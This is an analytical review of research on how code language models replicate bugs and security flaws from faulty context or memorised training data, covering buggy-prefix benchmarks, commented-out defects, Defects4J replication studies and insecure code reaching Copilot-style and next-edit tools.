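A less drastic method rewrites the suspicious line before completing the function. To find that line, it scores each token by subtracting its probability from that of the most likely token according to a language model. In Dinh and colleagues' example from `has_close_elements`, the model gives `==` a probability of 0.01 and `!=` a probability of 0.95, so `==` scores 0.94. The method selects the line with the highest-scoring token, and InCoder-6B, which can fill gaps in the middle of a file, rewrites it. The method selected the right line about 82% of the time on buggy-HumanEval and 53% on buggy-FixEval.

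The success of this search shows that a model can assign a very low probability to an operator and still complete the code as if the operator were correct. Its probabilities contain enough information to suspect the bug, but ordinary sampling makes little use of it.

The other method lets the model finish the function and then passes the whole program to RealiT, a program-repair model trained on small mistakes such as wrong operators and misused variables. RealiT suits buggy-HumanEval well because all the benchmark's bugs are wrong operators.

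The table shows CodeGen-2B's pass@1 in percent with each method, including what happens when there was no bug to fix.

| Method | buggy-HumanEval: buggy prefix | Correct prefix | buggy-FixEval: buggy prefix | Correct prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as usual | 3.1 | 54.9 | 4.3 | 37.8 |
| Remove the partial code | 9.3 | 9.3 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Rewrite a line, then complete | 24.9 | 49.6 | 7.2 | 37.0 |
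| Complete, then repair | 23.6 | 27.7 | 4.7 | 19.4 |

The two rewriting methods recovered a fair amount of the lost score on the artificial bugs, though their scores stayed far below the score for a correct prefix, and they recovered very little on the real bugs. Finding the faulty line was only part of the difficulty. When Dinh and colleagues gave the method the line containing the reversed operator, CodeGen-2B's score rose only from 24.9% to 29.6%.

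Whether a remedy is worth using depends on how often prefixes contain bugs. On buggy-HumanEval, rewriting a line first gains 21.8 points when there is a bug and costs 5.3 points when there isn't. It therefore helps on average if the share of buggy prefixes is greater than

$$\frac{5.3}{21.8 + 5.3} \approx 0.20.$$

The same calculation gives 57% for repairing the finished program and 88% for removing the partial code. A developer who used either method on every request would usually get worse results, unless most drafts were faulty. Dinh and colleagues note that bugs are rare in finished code but probably more common in work in progress, and recommend rewriting only when a bug is strongly suspected. On buggy-FixEval, lowering the threshold for suspicion from 0.9 to 0.3 cut the score on correct prefixes from 37.0% to 14.6% and did not improve the score on buggy ones.

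### Wrong functions that the model did not have to continue

In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) placed a finished function above the task to avoid obstructing the completion. They tested a version of Codex available through OpenAI's API and a CodeGen model with 6.2 billion parameters. They always took the most probable token, so each prompt produced one answer.

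Their "framing" test placed an irrelevant function above the real task. This function had the header and docstring of a random HumanEval problem and a one-line body such as `pass` or `raise NotImplementedError`. Codex's accuracy fell from 32.9% to between 2.4% and 10.6%, depending on the line. Averaged over the five lines they tried, 81% of Codex's answers contained the added line, compared with 4.5% when the irrelevant function was absent. Codex copied `return False` in about two thirds of its answers, even into functions whose headers specified a different return type.

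This is a very pure case of template copying, although most of the lines aren't really bugs. Programmers use `pass` as a placeholder for code they haven't written yet, and a file with one placeholder often has several. Jones and Steinhardt similarly suggest that functions on GitHub may tend to contain `pass` if the function before them does. A model could learn this pattern without learning anything about good and bad programmers.

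Their "anchoring" test comes closer to buggy context, because the function above the task is a wrong attempt at the same problem. It begins with the first few lines of the correct solution and then goes wrong. After it comes the real task, followed by the same few correct lines. Applied to the `squares` function, with one correct line, the prompt would look like this:

```python
def squares(n):
    result = []
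    for var in [n]:
        print(var)

def squares(n):
    """Return the squares of 1, 2, ..., n as a list."""
    result = []
```

Jones and Steinhardt varied the number of correct lines and tried two wrong endings. One prints the function's inputs in a loop, as above. The other joins the inputs together as text, stores the result in `tmp` and returns it. These are some of the accuracies for Codex, in percent:

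| Correct lines supplied | No wrong function | Wrong function with print loop | Wrong function with `return tmp` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.9 | 34.1 | 32.3 |
| 1 | 47.2 | 29.9 | 33.1 |
| 4 | 60.6 | 46.5 | 38.4 |
| 8 | 70.2 | 57.4 | 40.4 |

The first row is the most informative. When the prompt contained no correct lines, the wrong function did essentially no harm, since a difference of 1.2 points on 164 problems amounts to two problems. With one correct line, accuracy was 14 to 17 points lower than without the wrong function. (The rows cover different sets of problems, because short solutions drop out as the number of lines grows, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.)

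Copying by pattern matching is a good explanation for why the first row differs, though Jones and Steinhardt don't discuss the reason. In the example above, the prompt ends with `result = []`. The same line appears earlier, followed by `for var in [n]:`, so copying what came next would produce the loop again. When no correct lines are present, the prompt ends with a docstring, which the wrong function doesn't have, so there is much less to match. The framing test also fits this explanation, because the irrelevant function there did have a docstring, directly followed by the line that Codex copied.

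Competence inference explains these results less well. A wrong function is evidence about its author whether or not a correct line follows the next docstring, so accuracy should have fallen in the first row as well. The evidence isn't decisive, because a function that prints its inputs looks more like a debugging aid than the work of a poor programmer, and nothing in it states what it was supposed to do. A subtle error that contradicts the function's docstring would be a clearer sign of carelessness, and the faulty examples in the original Codex experiment contained errors of this kind.

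The copying was often partial. With one correct line supplied, 61% of Codex's answers contained the start of the print loop, but only 39% were exact copies of the wrong function. In 5.5% of all cases, Codex used the loop in a program that passed the tests. Jones and Steinhardt also gave the two functions different names to test whether the shared name was causing the repetition, and the results barely changed.

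### Faulty code inside comments

Programmers often disable code by turning it into a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program. Faulty code in a comment can't break the code around it, so any effect on a model's output must come from the model's use of the text. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect in two coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, running each with GPT-4o and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Unlike Codex and CodeGen, both models were trained to follow instructions.

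Huang and colleagues found commented-out code in 85% of 6,403 popular Python repositories. They also ran CodeQL, which searches code for known types of defect, on files where they could uncomment the code without causing syntax errors. It flagged about a fifth of the commented-out lines.

Huang and colleagues collected 1,000 Python files in which CodeQL had found a defect. They cut the defective snippet out of each file, turned it into a comment and put it back somewhere from eight lines above the gap to three lines below it. The assistant then had to fill the gap, and CodeQL checked whether the original defect had returned. The controls were the same files with no added comment, and the same files with a random defect-free piece of commented-out code of the same length.

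The table gives the number of defective results per 1,000 prompts. The first two columns for prompts with comments are averages over all eleven positions. The last two are for a comment one line below the gap, first without and then with the instruction "Do not refer to the commented-out code."

| Assistant and model | No comment | Full defective comment | Only first half of comment | Comment just below gap | Same, with instruction |
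|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, GPT-4o | 394 | 483 | 432 | 567 | 471 |
| Copilot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 416 | 502 | 475 | 630 | 567 |
| Cursor, GPT-4o | 426 | 533 | 562 | 499 | 390 |
| Cursor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 589 | 717 | 695 | 751 | 714 |

The full comment raised the number of defects by 21% to 25% on average. The largest relative increase for any single position was 58%, the figure given in the paper's abstract. It came from Copilot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where placing the comment three lines below the gap raised defects from 416 to 658. With both models, Copilot was much more sensitive to comments below the gap than above it, while Cursor showed no such pattern. Huang and colleagues suspect that Copilot's sensitivity comes from how it presents the code after the cursor to the model. If so, the same model can be more or less vulnerable depending on the software around it.

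Random comments led to fewer defects than defective comments did, so the content of the comment matters. But the experiment lacks the most important control, a comment containing a corrected version of the same snippet. The defective comment is the code that Huang and colleagues had removed from the gap, so it shows which function to call and which variables to use, as well as containing a defect. An assistant without the comment might avoid the defect only because it wrote something else entirely. A corrected comment would have given the same hints, so any remaining difference would have been due to the defect.

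Defects still increased when Huang and colleagues deleted the second half of the comment, and they conclude from this that the assistants do more than copy. That conclusion is too strong, because copying could also explain their main example. The defective snippet opens an encrypted connection with `ssl.wrap_socket` but doesn't specify a protocol version, which may allow an outdated and insecure one. An assistant that copied the function name from the first half of the comment and filled in the obvious inputs would also leave out the version, without any reasoning about the defect.

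In the paper, the instruction to ignore the comment reduced defects by at most 22%, but that percentage is of all defects, including those that appeared without any comment. The instruction removed a larger share of the defects that the comment added. For Cursor with GPT-4o, the comment added 73 defects and the instruction removed 109, leaving slightly fewer than with no comment. For Copilot with GPT-4o, the instruction removed a little over half of the added defects, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it removed 29% of them in Copilot and 23% in Cursor. These shares are approximate because Huang and colleagues did not test the instruction on files without the comment. Putting `<Vulnerable>` tags around the defective code had no consistent effect.

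Only 9 of these 1,000 defects were correctness problems, the kind that HumanEval measures, while 207 were security vulnerabilities and 340 concerned maintainability. The study therefore provides little evidence about pass@1. It does add good evidence that template copying persists after instruction training, because it measured whether the same defect returned in the same place. It cannot show whether a faulty comment makes an assistant more likely to introduce defects elsewhere in the file.

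### What is missing for newer models

The scores from 2022 and 2023 are now mainly of historical interest because they came from small base models that could only continue the text. A current assistant can usually point out or replace a faulty line. Searches for a buggy-prefix test on models from 2025 or 2026, especially thinking models, found none, although one may exist under another name.

*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) studied a related case, in which the mistake was in the instruction instead of the code. When asked to judge the instruction, the five models usually recognised that it was wrong, but they still followed it when they wrote code. More reasoning did not produce more correct patches, partly because it used up the tokens available for the answer. If the same is true of a buggy prefix, a thinking model might identify `-=` as a mistake and still build on it, but an explicit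 instruction probably influences a model more than a line in a draft does.

Models may also have difficulty detecting the bug. Salesforce reports that 12 frontier models did not reliably find and repair faults in programs that looked nearly correct. Those programs were complete, which should make them easier to judge than unfinished ones. In *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026), models had to adapt existing code to a new setting, and one way they failed was by overlooking a bug in the original and repeating it.

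Models do better when they are told that something has gone wrong. *Executing as You Generate* (2026) describes a system that runs code while the model is still writing it and stops at the first error. The model then continues from its own partial program and the error message. On three of four benchmarks, this resolved the error 2 to 44 percentage points more often than waiting for the complete program. An error counted as resolved if it disappeared, even if the program still failed some tests. The method also relies on error messages, which many bugs, including the one in `below_zero`, don't produce.

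A direct test would be fairly easy to run, because Dinh and colleagues published their datasets and code. Each model would complete the same buggy prefixes twice, once with an instruction to continue the code exactly as it stands and once with permission to change it. A large improvement with permission would point to obstruction. Memorised solutions, which normally inflate a model's score, could lower it on old HumanEval problems, because Dinh and colleagues selected buggy prefixes for which the memorised ending fails.

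## Code that once had a real bug: context or memory?

When a developer fixes a bug in a real project, the project's history records both the faulty line and its replacement. In several experiments, researchers cut the file off just before the faulty line and let a model write what comes next. The model's line may match the old bug, the fix or neither.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) give an example in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*. A Java method has two objects, `p1` and `p2`, and needs an iterator (an object for stepping through the parts of a structure) for each. Slightly simplified, the original code was:

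```java
PathIterator iterator1 = p1.getPathIterator(null);
PathIterator iterator2 = p1.getPathIterator(null);
```

The second line should use `p2`. GPT-3.5 received only the code before that line and made the same mistake.

Unlike a buggy prefix, this input stopped before the mistake, so it may not contain any bugs. Obstruction can't explain the match, then, and competence inference is an unlikely explanation if the earlier code is sound. The model may have memorised the bug, since the file is public. But a model could also produce this bug by copying the correct first line and changing only the variable's name. The developer probably made the same mistake when copying and pasting, so a model that predicts what programmers typically write might make it too, even if it had never seen this file.

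The design has a selection effect, since every test case is a place where a human went wrong. In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) cut off C and C++ files just before 152 known security flaws and had Copilot continue them. Copilot wrote the old flaw in about 33% of cases and the fix in about 25%, and they conclude that it is not as bad as human developers. But the way they chose the cases means that the developers failed in all of them, so Copilot could hardly have done worse.

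### Replicated bugs in Defects4J

Guo and colleagues took their main test cases from Defects4J, a collection of bugs from open-source Java projects that researchers have used for years to test program-repair tools. They kept the 546 bugs whose fix changed existing lines. They gave each model the code before the faulty line and scored only the first line it wrote.

They compared that line with the old bug and with the fix, using a similarity score. If *s* is the new line, *t* is the line it is compared with, and *L* is the length of the longer one, the score is

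$$\text{score}(s,t) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\text{LCS}(s,t)}{L} + \left(1 - \frac{d(s,t)}{L}\right)\right].$$

LCS is the largest number of characters that appear in both lines in the same order, and *d* is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one line into the other. Identical lines score 1. A new line that scores below 0.4 against both versions counts as neither, and any other line counts as correct or buggy depending on which version it resembles more.

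The table gives the results as percentages of the 546 cases. The last column is for a comparison set of 546 ordinary lines, which Guo and colleagues chose from the same files where possible and matched by type of statement.

| Model | Exact fix | Exact bug | Closer to fix | Closer to bug | Neither | Ordinary line, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.7 | 27.8 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 33.9 | 33.5 |
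| GPT-3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 | 18.5 | 15.9 | 26.0 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 19.6 | 17.4 | 39.9 | 29.9 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 10.4 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 19.2 | 48.7 | 26.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 6.2 | 3.3 | 16.1 | 18.7 | 55.7 | 18.5 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 5.7 | 4.9 | 11.7 | 16.1 | 61.0 | 15.6 |
| CodeGen-350M | 5.5 | 4.8 | 17.8 | 21.8 | 50.2 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 32.2 | 29.9 |

On average across the first seven models, 151 lines counted as correct and 149 as buggy. GPT-4 wrote the exact correct line in 12.27% of bug-prone cases and 29.85% of ordinary ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that bug-prone code is much harder to complete.

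Part of that gap comes from how the two sets were built. An ordinary line has one historical version, which counts as correct, but a bug-prone line has two, and the one the developer wrote first counts as wrong. A model that predicted what the developer first typed would do well on ordinary lines and fail on every bug-prone one. GPT-4 exactly reproduced one of the two versions in 23.1% of the bug-prone cases, so counting either version as correct shrinks the gap from about 18 points to 7.

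The paper's most prominent figure is that 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, but the published counts give somewhat lower rates. Pooling the seven models gives 415 exact copies among 1,043 buggy lines, or 39.8%, and averaging the models' separate percentages gives 36.7%. The rate also varied widely between models, from 15% for Gemma-7B to 82.61% for GPT-4o.

### What the similarity score can miss

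Suppose the fix is `i <= n` and the old bug is `i < n`. If a model writes `i <= m`, the line scores 0.83 against the fix and 0.67 against the bug, so it counts as correct, although `m` may be the wrong variable or may not exist. The line `n >= i` is equivalent to the fix but scores only 0.50 against it. A correct solution that starts with a different statement, such as a separate check for a missing value, may count as neither the fix nor the bug.

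Guo and colleagues say they couldn't run the code because they had only completed single lines. For bugs confined to one line, they could have put the new line back into the finished file and run the project's tests. Instead, they asked ten volunteers to classify completions, and the score matched the volunteers' classifications in 251 of 300 cases. This agreement suggests that the score measures resemblance well, but the volunteers also judged the lines by reading them. The exact matches are the most trustworthy results, and the near matches are fairly weak evidence of whether the code works.

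### Reasoning and choosing among several answers

DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model released in early 2025, showed the same pattern. About 35% of its lines counted as correct and 33% as buggy, and 36.5% of the buggy lines were exact copies of the old bug, close to GPT-4's 38.3%. One possible reason is that the prompt contained no mistake for the model to find, so it would have had to anticipate one it had not yet made. The experiment covers only one thinking model, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

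Guo and colleagues also generated several candidate lines for each case and chose among them in three ways: taking the candidate most similar to the others, asking a language model to pick the best one, or using a smaller model trained on about 100,000 bug fixes. When the candidates came from different models, the chosen line was correct in 51.0% of cases with the first method, 48.9% with the second and 47.5% with the third, excluding lines that matched neither version. None of the methods did much better than chance. Choosing the most typical candidate can't help much if that candidate contains the bug, and a single line apparently contains little that the smaller model could use to distinguish the old bug from its fix.

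### Signs that GPT-4o remembered the benchmark

GPT-4o exactly reproduced one of the two historical versions in 55.5% of the bug-prone cases, but only 33.5% of the ordinary lines. Bug-prone lines give a model two versions to match, but every other model in the table still had fewer exact matches on them than on ordinary lines. If the cause were only general familiarity with these projects, GPT-4o should have reproduced the ordinary lines about as often. Its training data may have included copies of Defects4J itself or the many discussions of Defects4J bugs.

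Guo and colleagues ran a second test on ConDefects, a collection of faults from October 2021 to September 2023, which models are less likely to have seen. GPT-4o wrote the exact bug in 6.2% of these cases, compared with 27.8% on Defects4J. Exact copies made up 21% of its buggy lines on ConDefects and 83% on Defects4J. The two collections differ in more than age, but exact matches don't seem to be generally rarer on ConDefects, since Gemma-7B wrote the exact bug in 5.9% of cases there and 3.3% on Defects4J.

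Taking 6.2% as the rate at which GPT-4o would write the exact bug without remembering it, memory would account for about 78% of its exact copies on Defects4J:

$$\frac{27.8 - 6.2}{27.8} \approx 0.78.$$

This is a rough estimate, since GPT-4o may have memorised some of ConDefects too. The same calculation gives no memory effect for Gemma-7B. Guo and colleagues correctly emphasise that correct and buggy completions were about equally common on both collections, but that comparison does not show this large drop in exact copies.

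### Simple, stupid bugs

In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) applied the design to far more cases. A "simple, stupid bug" is easy to fix once found, is confined to one statement, and fits one of 16 patterns, such as a wrong variable name or a call to the wrong method. The researchers took a large collection of such bugs from popular Java projects and removed duplicates and cases where the fix had also changed other code, which left 16,899. The code before the bug was therefore the same in the faulty and fixed versions, so it could not make either one more likely by, for instance, containing a variable that only the faulty version used.

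The largest Codex model, Davinci, wrote the exact bug in 4,452 cases (26%) and the exact fix in 2,267 (13%). In the other 60%, it wrote something else. Jesse and colleagues checked 401 of those cases by hand and judged 90% of them wrong in some other way, so the count of exact bugs greatly understates how often Codex failed.

Larger models from the same family did somewhat better. CodeGen's ratio of bugs to fixes fell from 1.94 at 350 million parameters to 1.30 at 16 billion. Exact bugs rose from 3,709 to 4,299, but exact fixes rose much faster.

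Jesse and colleagues also found that Codex assigned about the same probability to its output, on average, when it wrote the bug as when it wrote the fix, and a lower probability when it wrote something else. A coding tool therefore couldn't filter out these bugs simply by rejecting low-probability lines.

Bugs that Codex reproduced had survived for a median of 265 commits (saved changes to the project) before anybody fixed them, compared with 106 for bugs where Codex wrote the fix. Memory could explain this difference, because a bug that survives longer has more time to spread into copies of the project. The difference could also arise if some bugs look right, because they would mislead both reviewers and models.

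The dates also leave open whether the model saw the bugs in training. Developers had fixed all the bugs by February 2019, and OpenAI collected the training data in 2020 or later. Jesse and colleagues argue that any version that leaked into the training data was therefore most likely the fixed one, but copies made before the fix may still have contained the bug.

### What comments changed

Jesse and colleagues then added a short comment above the place where the bug had been. A separate model wrote the comment after seeing the surrounding statements and either the fixed line or the buggy one. They also told Codex to fix bugs in the function, with and without showing it the faulty expression and its correction. The table gives Davinci's exact matches in the 16,899 cases.

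| Added to the prompt | Exact bugs | Exact fixes | Bugs per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,452 | 2,267 | 1.96 |
| Comment based on the fixed line | 5,329 | 5,149 | 1.03 |
| Comment based on the buggy line | 6,072 | 3,880 | 1.56 |
| Instruction to fix bugs | 6,228 | 4,814 | 1.29 |
| Instruction plus the bug and its fix | 6,565 | 6,055 | 1.08 |

Davinci wrote more than twice as many exact fixes when the prompt included a comment based on the fixed line. But the comment revealed part of the answer, because a model wrote it from the correct code. A programmer who knows what the next line should do can write a similar comment, but an automatic tool working before the line exists can't.

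Comments based on the buggy line also improved the ratio for Codex, and Jesse and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of relevant comments leads it to write better code. A simpler explanation is that the buggy line is nearly correct, so a description of it may still mention the right method and variables. An irrelevant comment of the same length would have been a useful control. For the PolyCoder and CodeGen models, comments based on the buggy line made the ratio 13% to 19% worse than it was with no comment.

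Comparing the two kinds of comment gives the clearest evidence of a context effect in these experiments, because the training data and the preceding code stay the same. When the comment was based on the buggy line, Davinci wrote 14% more exact bugs and 25% fewer exact fixes than when the comment was based on the fixed line. The comment therefore influenced which version Codex wrote, regardless of what the model had memorized. Faulty code may have a larger or smaller effect than these faulty descriptions did.

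In the last row of the table, the prompt included the correct expression, labeled as the fixed version. Davinci still wrote the bug slightly more often than the fix. Adding the two expressions to the instruction did help overall, producing 1,241 more fixes and only 337 more bugs.

### Searching the training data for the bug

None of this shows whether a particular bug was in a model's training data. Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested that directly for the same 16,899 bugs, using five base models. Three were different sizes of StarCoder2, whose code training data, The Stack v2, can be inspected. The other two, Mellum-4B and SmolLM3, were trained on The Stack v2 and other data.

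The Stack v2 holds 68 terabytes, so Al-Kaswan and colleagues searched a compressed index of it called a Data Portrait. A program builds the index by splitting each file into consecutive 50-character pieces, ignoring spaces and line breaks, and storing a short code for each piece. Any passage of at least 99 characters that occurs in the training data must contain one complete piece, so the researchers padded shorter lines on both sides with the surrounding code until they reached 99 characters. The index wrongly reports a match about once in a thousand searches.

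A match may cover only text that the buggy and fixed versions share, which would make both appear to be in the training data. If only one version matches, the matching text almost certainly includes the part that differs. The groups in which only the bug or only the fix was found in the training data are therefore the most reliable for studying memory.

The table gives the size of each group and how often StarCoder2-7B favoured the fix by two measures of probability.

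| Found in the training data | Cases | Share of cases | Fix favoured by lowest token probability | Fix favoured by perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 11,286 | 67% | 76% | 57% |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 14% | 68% | 62% |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 7% | 78% | 44% |
| Both versions | 2,169 | 13% | 73% | 51% |

In two thirds of the cases, neither the buggy nor the fixed version appeared in the training data. When only one version appeared, it was the fixed one about twice as often as the buggy one. The bugs that appeared without their fixes had remained in the code for an average of 14,152 commits, more than twice the average for the whole dataset.

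Al-Kaswan and colleagues then had each model write five completions per case and counted exact matches. They report the rates in charts, without stating percentages. In every group, models wrote the bug considerably more often than the fix, even when only the fix had been in the training data. The models reproduced bugs most often when the training data contained only the bug and least often when it contained neither version. Having only the fix in the training data made StarCoder2 slightly more likely to write it and barely affected SmolLM3.

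So memory matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because these models also wrote bugs they had never seen more often than fixes they had never seen. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that the bugs may resemble common coding mistakes, which would make them a natural continuation of the code. That would fit the copied `p1` well.

Memory probably matters most where the surrounding code gives little guidance. For example, the right timeout or buffer size often can't be worked out from the preceding lines. For bugs that consisted of a wrong number, Mellum-4B assigned the fix a higher average probability than the bug in 87 of 118 cases when only the fix had been in the training data. When only the bug had been there, the bug received the higher probability in 102 of 158 cases.

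### Favouring the fix but writing the bug

The two probability measures in the table disagree about what the model prefers. The lowest token probability is the probability of the least expected token in the line. By this measure, StarCoder2-7B favoured the fix in every group. Perplexity reflects the average probability over all the tokens, with lower values for more expected text, and by this measure the model favoured the bug when only the bug had been in its training data. (Mellum-4B seems to be an exception, but its published perplexity results contradict its results for the geometric mean, which must produce the same ranking.)

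Al-Kaswan and colleagues take the lowest-probability result to mean that the model "knows" the fix is more probable, even though it often writes the bug. The arithmetic doesn't require such a conflict. The chance of generating a line depends on the product of its token probabilities, not on the lowest one. Suppose the fix has three tokens with probability 0.5 each, while the bug's tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. The lowest-probability measure favours the fix, but the model will write the bug more often:

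$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.324 \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad 0.5^3 = 0.125.$$

The preference figures also count every case equally, including the many in which the model is unlikely to write either version. Exact matches come mainly from cases where at least one version is fairly probable, and in most of those the bug may be more probable than the fix. The preference measure could still be useful for ranking candidate lines, but it is weak evidence that the model recognises the bug as wrong.

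### How much is memory, and how to find out

For StarCoder2, the training-data search puts a rough limit on the role of memory. Only 19.4% of the bugs occurred in its data, alone or together with the fix. Suppose a model reproduces those bugs *k* times as often as unseen ones, and memory causes the whole difference. Memory's share of all reproduced bugs is then

$$\frac{0.194(k-1)}{1 + 0.194(k-1)}.$$

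If the model reproduces seen bugs twice as often as unseen ones, memory explains 16% of all reproduced bugs. If it reproduces them three times as often, memory explains 28%. The rate for seen bugs would have to be more than six times the rate for unseen ones for memory to explain half. The calculation misses bugs that the model saw in a slightly different form. It also attributes to memory any bugs that are common in training data and easy to write independently.

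Memory therefore probably accounts for a minority of the small bugs that StarCoder2 reproduces, but for most of GPT-4o's exact copies on Defects4J. A well-known benchmark is a poor basis for estimating how often models replicate bugs in private or recent code.

Newer bugs would help separate context from memory, provided that the faulty line itself was written after the model's training data ended. *The GitHub Recent Bugs Dataset for Evaluating LLM-based Debugging Applications* contains 76 Java bugs that developers fixed after September 2021, when the training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ended. These bugs suit tests of program repair, because the model can't have memorised the fixes. They could be worse than older bugs for studying replication, because a bug from 2018 that was fixed in 2022 may be in the training data without its correction. Newer models have trained on later data, so the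 experiment needs a new collection of bugs for each generation.

Another approach is to disguise familiar code, for example by renaming its variables without changing what it does. A model that relies on remembering the exact code should then reproduce the old bug less often. *Quantifying Memorization Advantage in Code LLMs* (2026) uses similarly altered inputs to measure how much eight open models benefit from having seen test data before.

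An experiment to separate memory from context would have to vary both. It would use one set of bugs from the model's training data and another from code written after that data was collected, matched for type and difficulty. Each prompt would have two versions, one with only correct code before the point where the model takes over and one with a similar bug planted there. If the model, given correct code, reproduced the exact bugs from the first set more often than those from the second, that would point to memory. If the planted bug made the model reproduce more bugs from the second set, that increase would have to come from the context.

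## Insecure code elsewhere in the project: from Copilot to coding agents

A security vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Ordinary tests often miss it, because the program works for ordinary users. Suppose a website has to delete a subscriber from its database. For a normal email address, these two lines of Python do the same thing:

```python
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscriptions WHERE email = '%s'" % email)
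cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscriptions WHERE email = %s", (email,))
```

The upper line pastes the address into a database command written in SQL. If a visitor enters `' OR '1'='1` as the address, the command's condition is always true, and the database deletes every subscription. This flaw is called SQL injection. The lower line sends the address separately from the command, so the database treats it only as data.

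In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) used SQL injection to test how changes in the prompt affect GitHub Copilot, which then ran on a descendant of Codex. They had Copilot write a function that removes an address from all subscriptions. For each version of the prompt, they collected up to 25 suggestions and checked the valid ones for the flaw with CodeQL.

| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable suggestions | Share |
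|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 | 24% |
| Secure database function added above | 0 of 18 | 0% |
| Vulnerable database function added above | 17 of 18 | 94% |
| Database login read from the system's settings | 8 of 25 | 32% |
| "In a secure manner" added to the comment | 10 of 25 | 40% |
| Misspelled names and comments | 13 of 23 | 57% |

The added function was separate from the task, so the vulnerable version was a faulty example like those in the Codex experiment. It raised the share of vulnerable suggestions by 70 percentage points, and the secure version lowered it by 24.

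These numbers come from a single task, and even trivial changes to the prompt changed the result a lot. Asking for secure code seemed to make the suggestions less secure, which is probably noise or a quirk of the wording. But no other change, including one to the file's named author, had an effect close to the vulnerable function's 70 points, and only the secure function eliminated the flaw. Pearce and colleagues suggest that vulnerable SQL in a project is the best predictor of more vulnerable SQL there, and that Copilot had learned this pattern.

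Reading the database login from the system's settings is good practice because it keeps passwords out of the code, but it did nothing to prevent SQL injection. In another task from Pearce and colleagues, where the risk was a password written into the code, Copilot did better when the prompt contained similar lines. They suspect that good code tends to appear near other good code. A simpler explanation is that those lines gave Copilot an example of how to handle passwords, which helped in that task but was irrelevant to SQL injection.

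### A test on newer models that found little effect

*SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security research on AI and code, reports an experiment that seems to contradict the Copilot result. The experiment used 200 C and C++ functions from BigVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities and their patches. Six models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were given either the vulnerable or the patched version of each function and then wrote a new one. A language model judged whether the new function contained the same type of flaw as the vulnerable version.

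On average, it found the flaw in 45.4% of the new functions after patched examples and 48.7% after vulnerable ones. The difference ranged from 1.0 percentage points for GPT-4o to 5.5 for Gemini and was not statistically significant for any model. Wu and colleagues conclude that models don't learn vulnerabilities from a single example and that showing them patched code doesn't help.

Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. Under the main prompt, the model had to write a function that solved a different problem in a different domain, without copying the example's logic. If the example doesn't check the length of a network packet, a function that calculates interest may offer no opportunity for the same mistake. In the Copilot test, both the example and the task required a database query.

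This can't be the whole explanation if the survey's other results are right. Wu and colleagues also tried three prompts that asked for code more similar to the example. One told the model to use exactly the same patterns and to follow the example's approach to error handling "(or lack thereof)". They report consistent results across all the prompts but give no separate figures for each one.

The measurement is a more serious problem. Suppose the judge flags a share *t* of the functions that really have the flaw and a share *f* of those that don't. The difference it reports is then

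$$\text{observed difference} = (t - f) \times \text{true difference}.$$

With *t* = 70% and *f* = 40% (invented figures), a true difference of 10 points would appear as 3. Elsewhere in the survey, the same six models scored only 0.61 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect, at detecting vulnerabilities in real functions. Running the code against attacks would have avoided this problem.

The experiment was also small. With 200 functions in each group, a difference for one model has to reach about 10 points to be statistically significant. All six differences were in the direction expected if models copy flaws from the prompt. In the paper's paired counts, an average of 47.8 of the 200 cases per model showed the flaw only after the vulnerable example and 31.2 only after the patched one. Those counts would imply a difference of about 8 points, which doesn't fit the 3.3 reported in the paper's table.

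The experiment therefore can't rule out a moderate effect. It also had no condition without an example, so it can't show whether including patched code is better than including no example. But the results make it unlikely that one vulnerable function has an effect on these models nearly as large as the one in the Copilot test, at least when the new task is unrelated.

### What an editor adds to the prompt

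Many code editors now offer next-edit suggestions. After the developer changes something, the editor proposes another change, possibly elsewhere in the project, and the developer can accept it by pressing Tab. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines how two such tools build their prompts. Besides the code around the cursor, a prompt can contain recent edits, recently viewed files and functions defined elsewhere, so a developer may not know that insecure code has reached the model.

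The tests of Zeta, the model behind the Zed editor, used Java code. In each test case, the code at the cursor did not contain the flaw, and the insecure code appeared in only one other part of the prompt. There were ten test cases for each part, each run ten times.

When the recent edits contained queries vulnerable to SQL injection, Zeta wrote another such query in 33% of runs, even though the code around the cursor used safe queries. In another experiment, where the project's test code opened files without checking their paths, Zeta omitted the check from the main program in 100% of runs.

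The two tests involved different flaws, so they don't show that other files are three times as dangerous as recent edits. Lyu and colleagues also describe no matching runs with secure code in the same places, and some of these flaws would probably have appeared anyway. When the prompt called for encryption or hashing and contained no insecure example, Zeta used a weak method in 90% of runs. A model that does this may often leave out path checks too.

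Two of their other tests need no such baseline, because a model can't guess a particular password or key and must have copied it from the prompt. In one, the developer typed a password into the code and immediately deleted it, but it remained in the edit history. In every run, Zeta suggested putting it back. In the other, a secret key from a recently viewed settings file appeared in 70% of suggestions. Leaking a password is different from repeating a programming mistake, but these tests do show a model copying material from outside the file, including text the developer had deleted.

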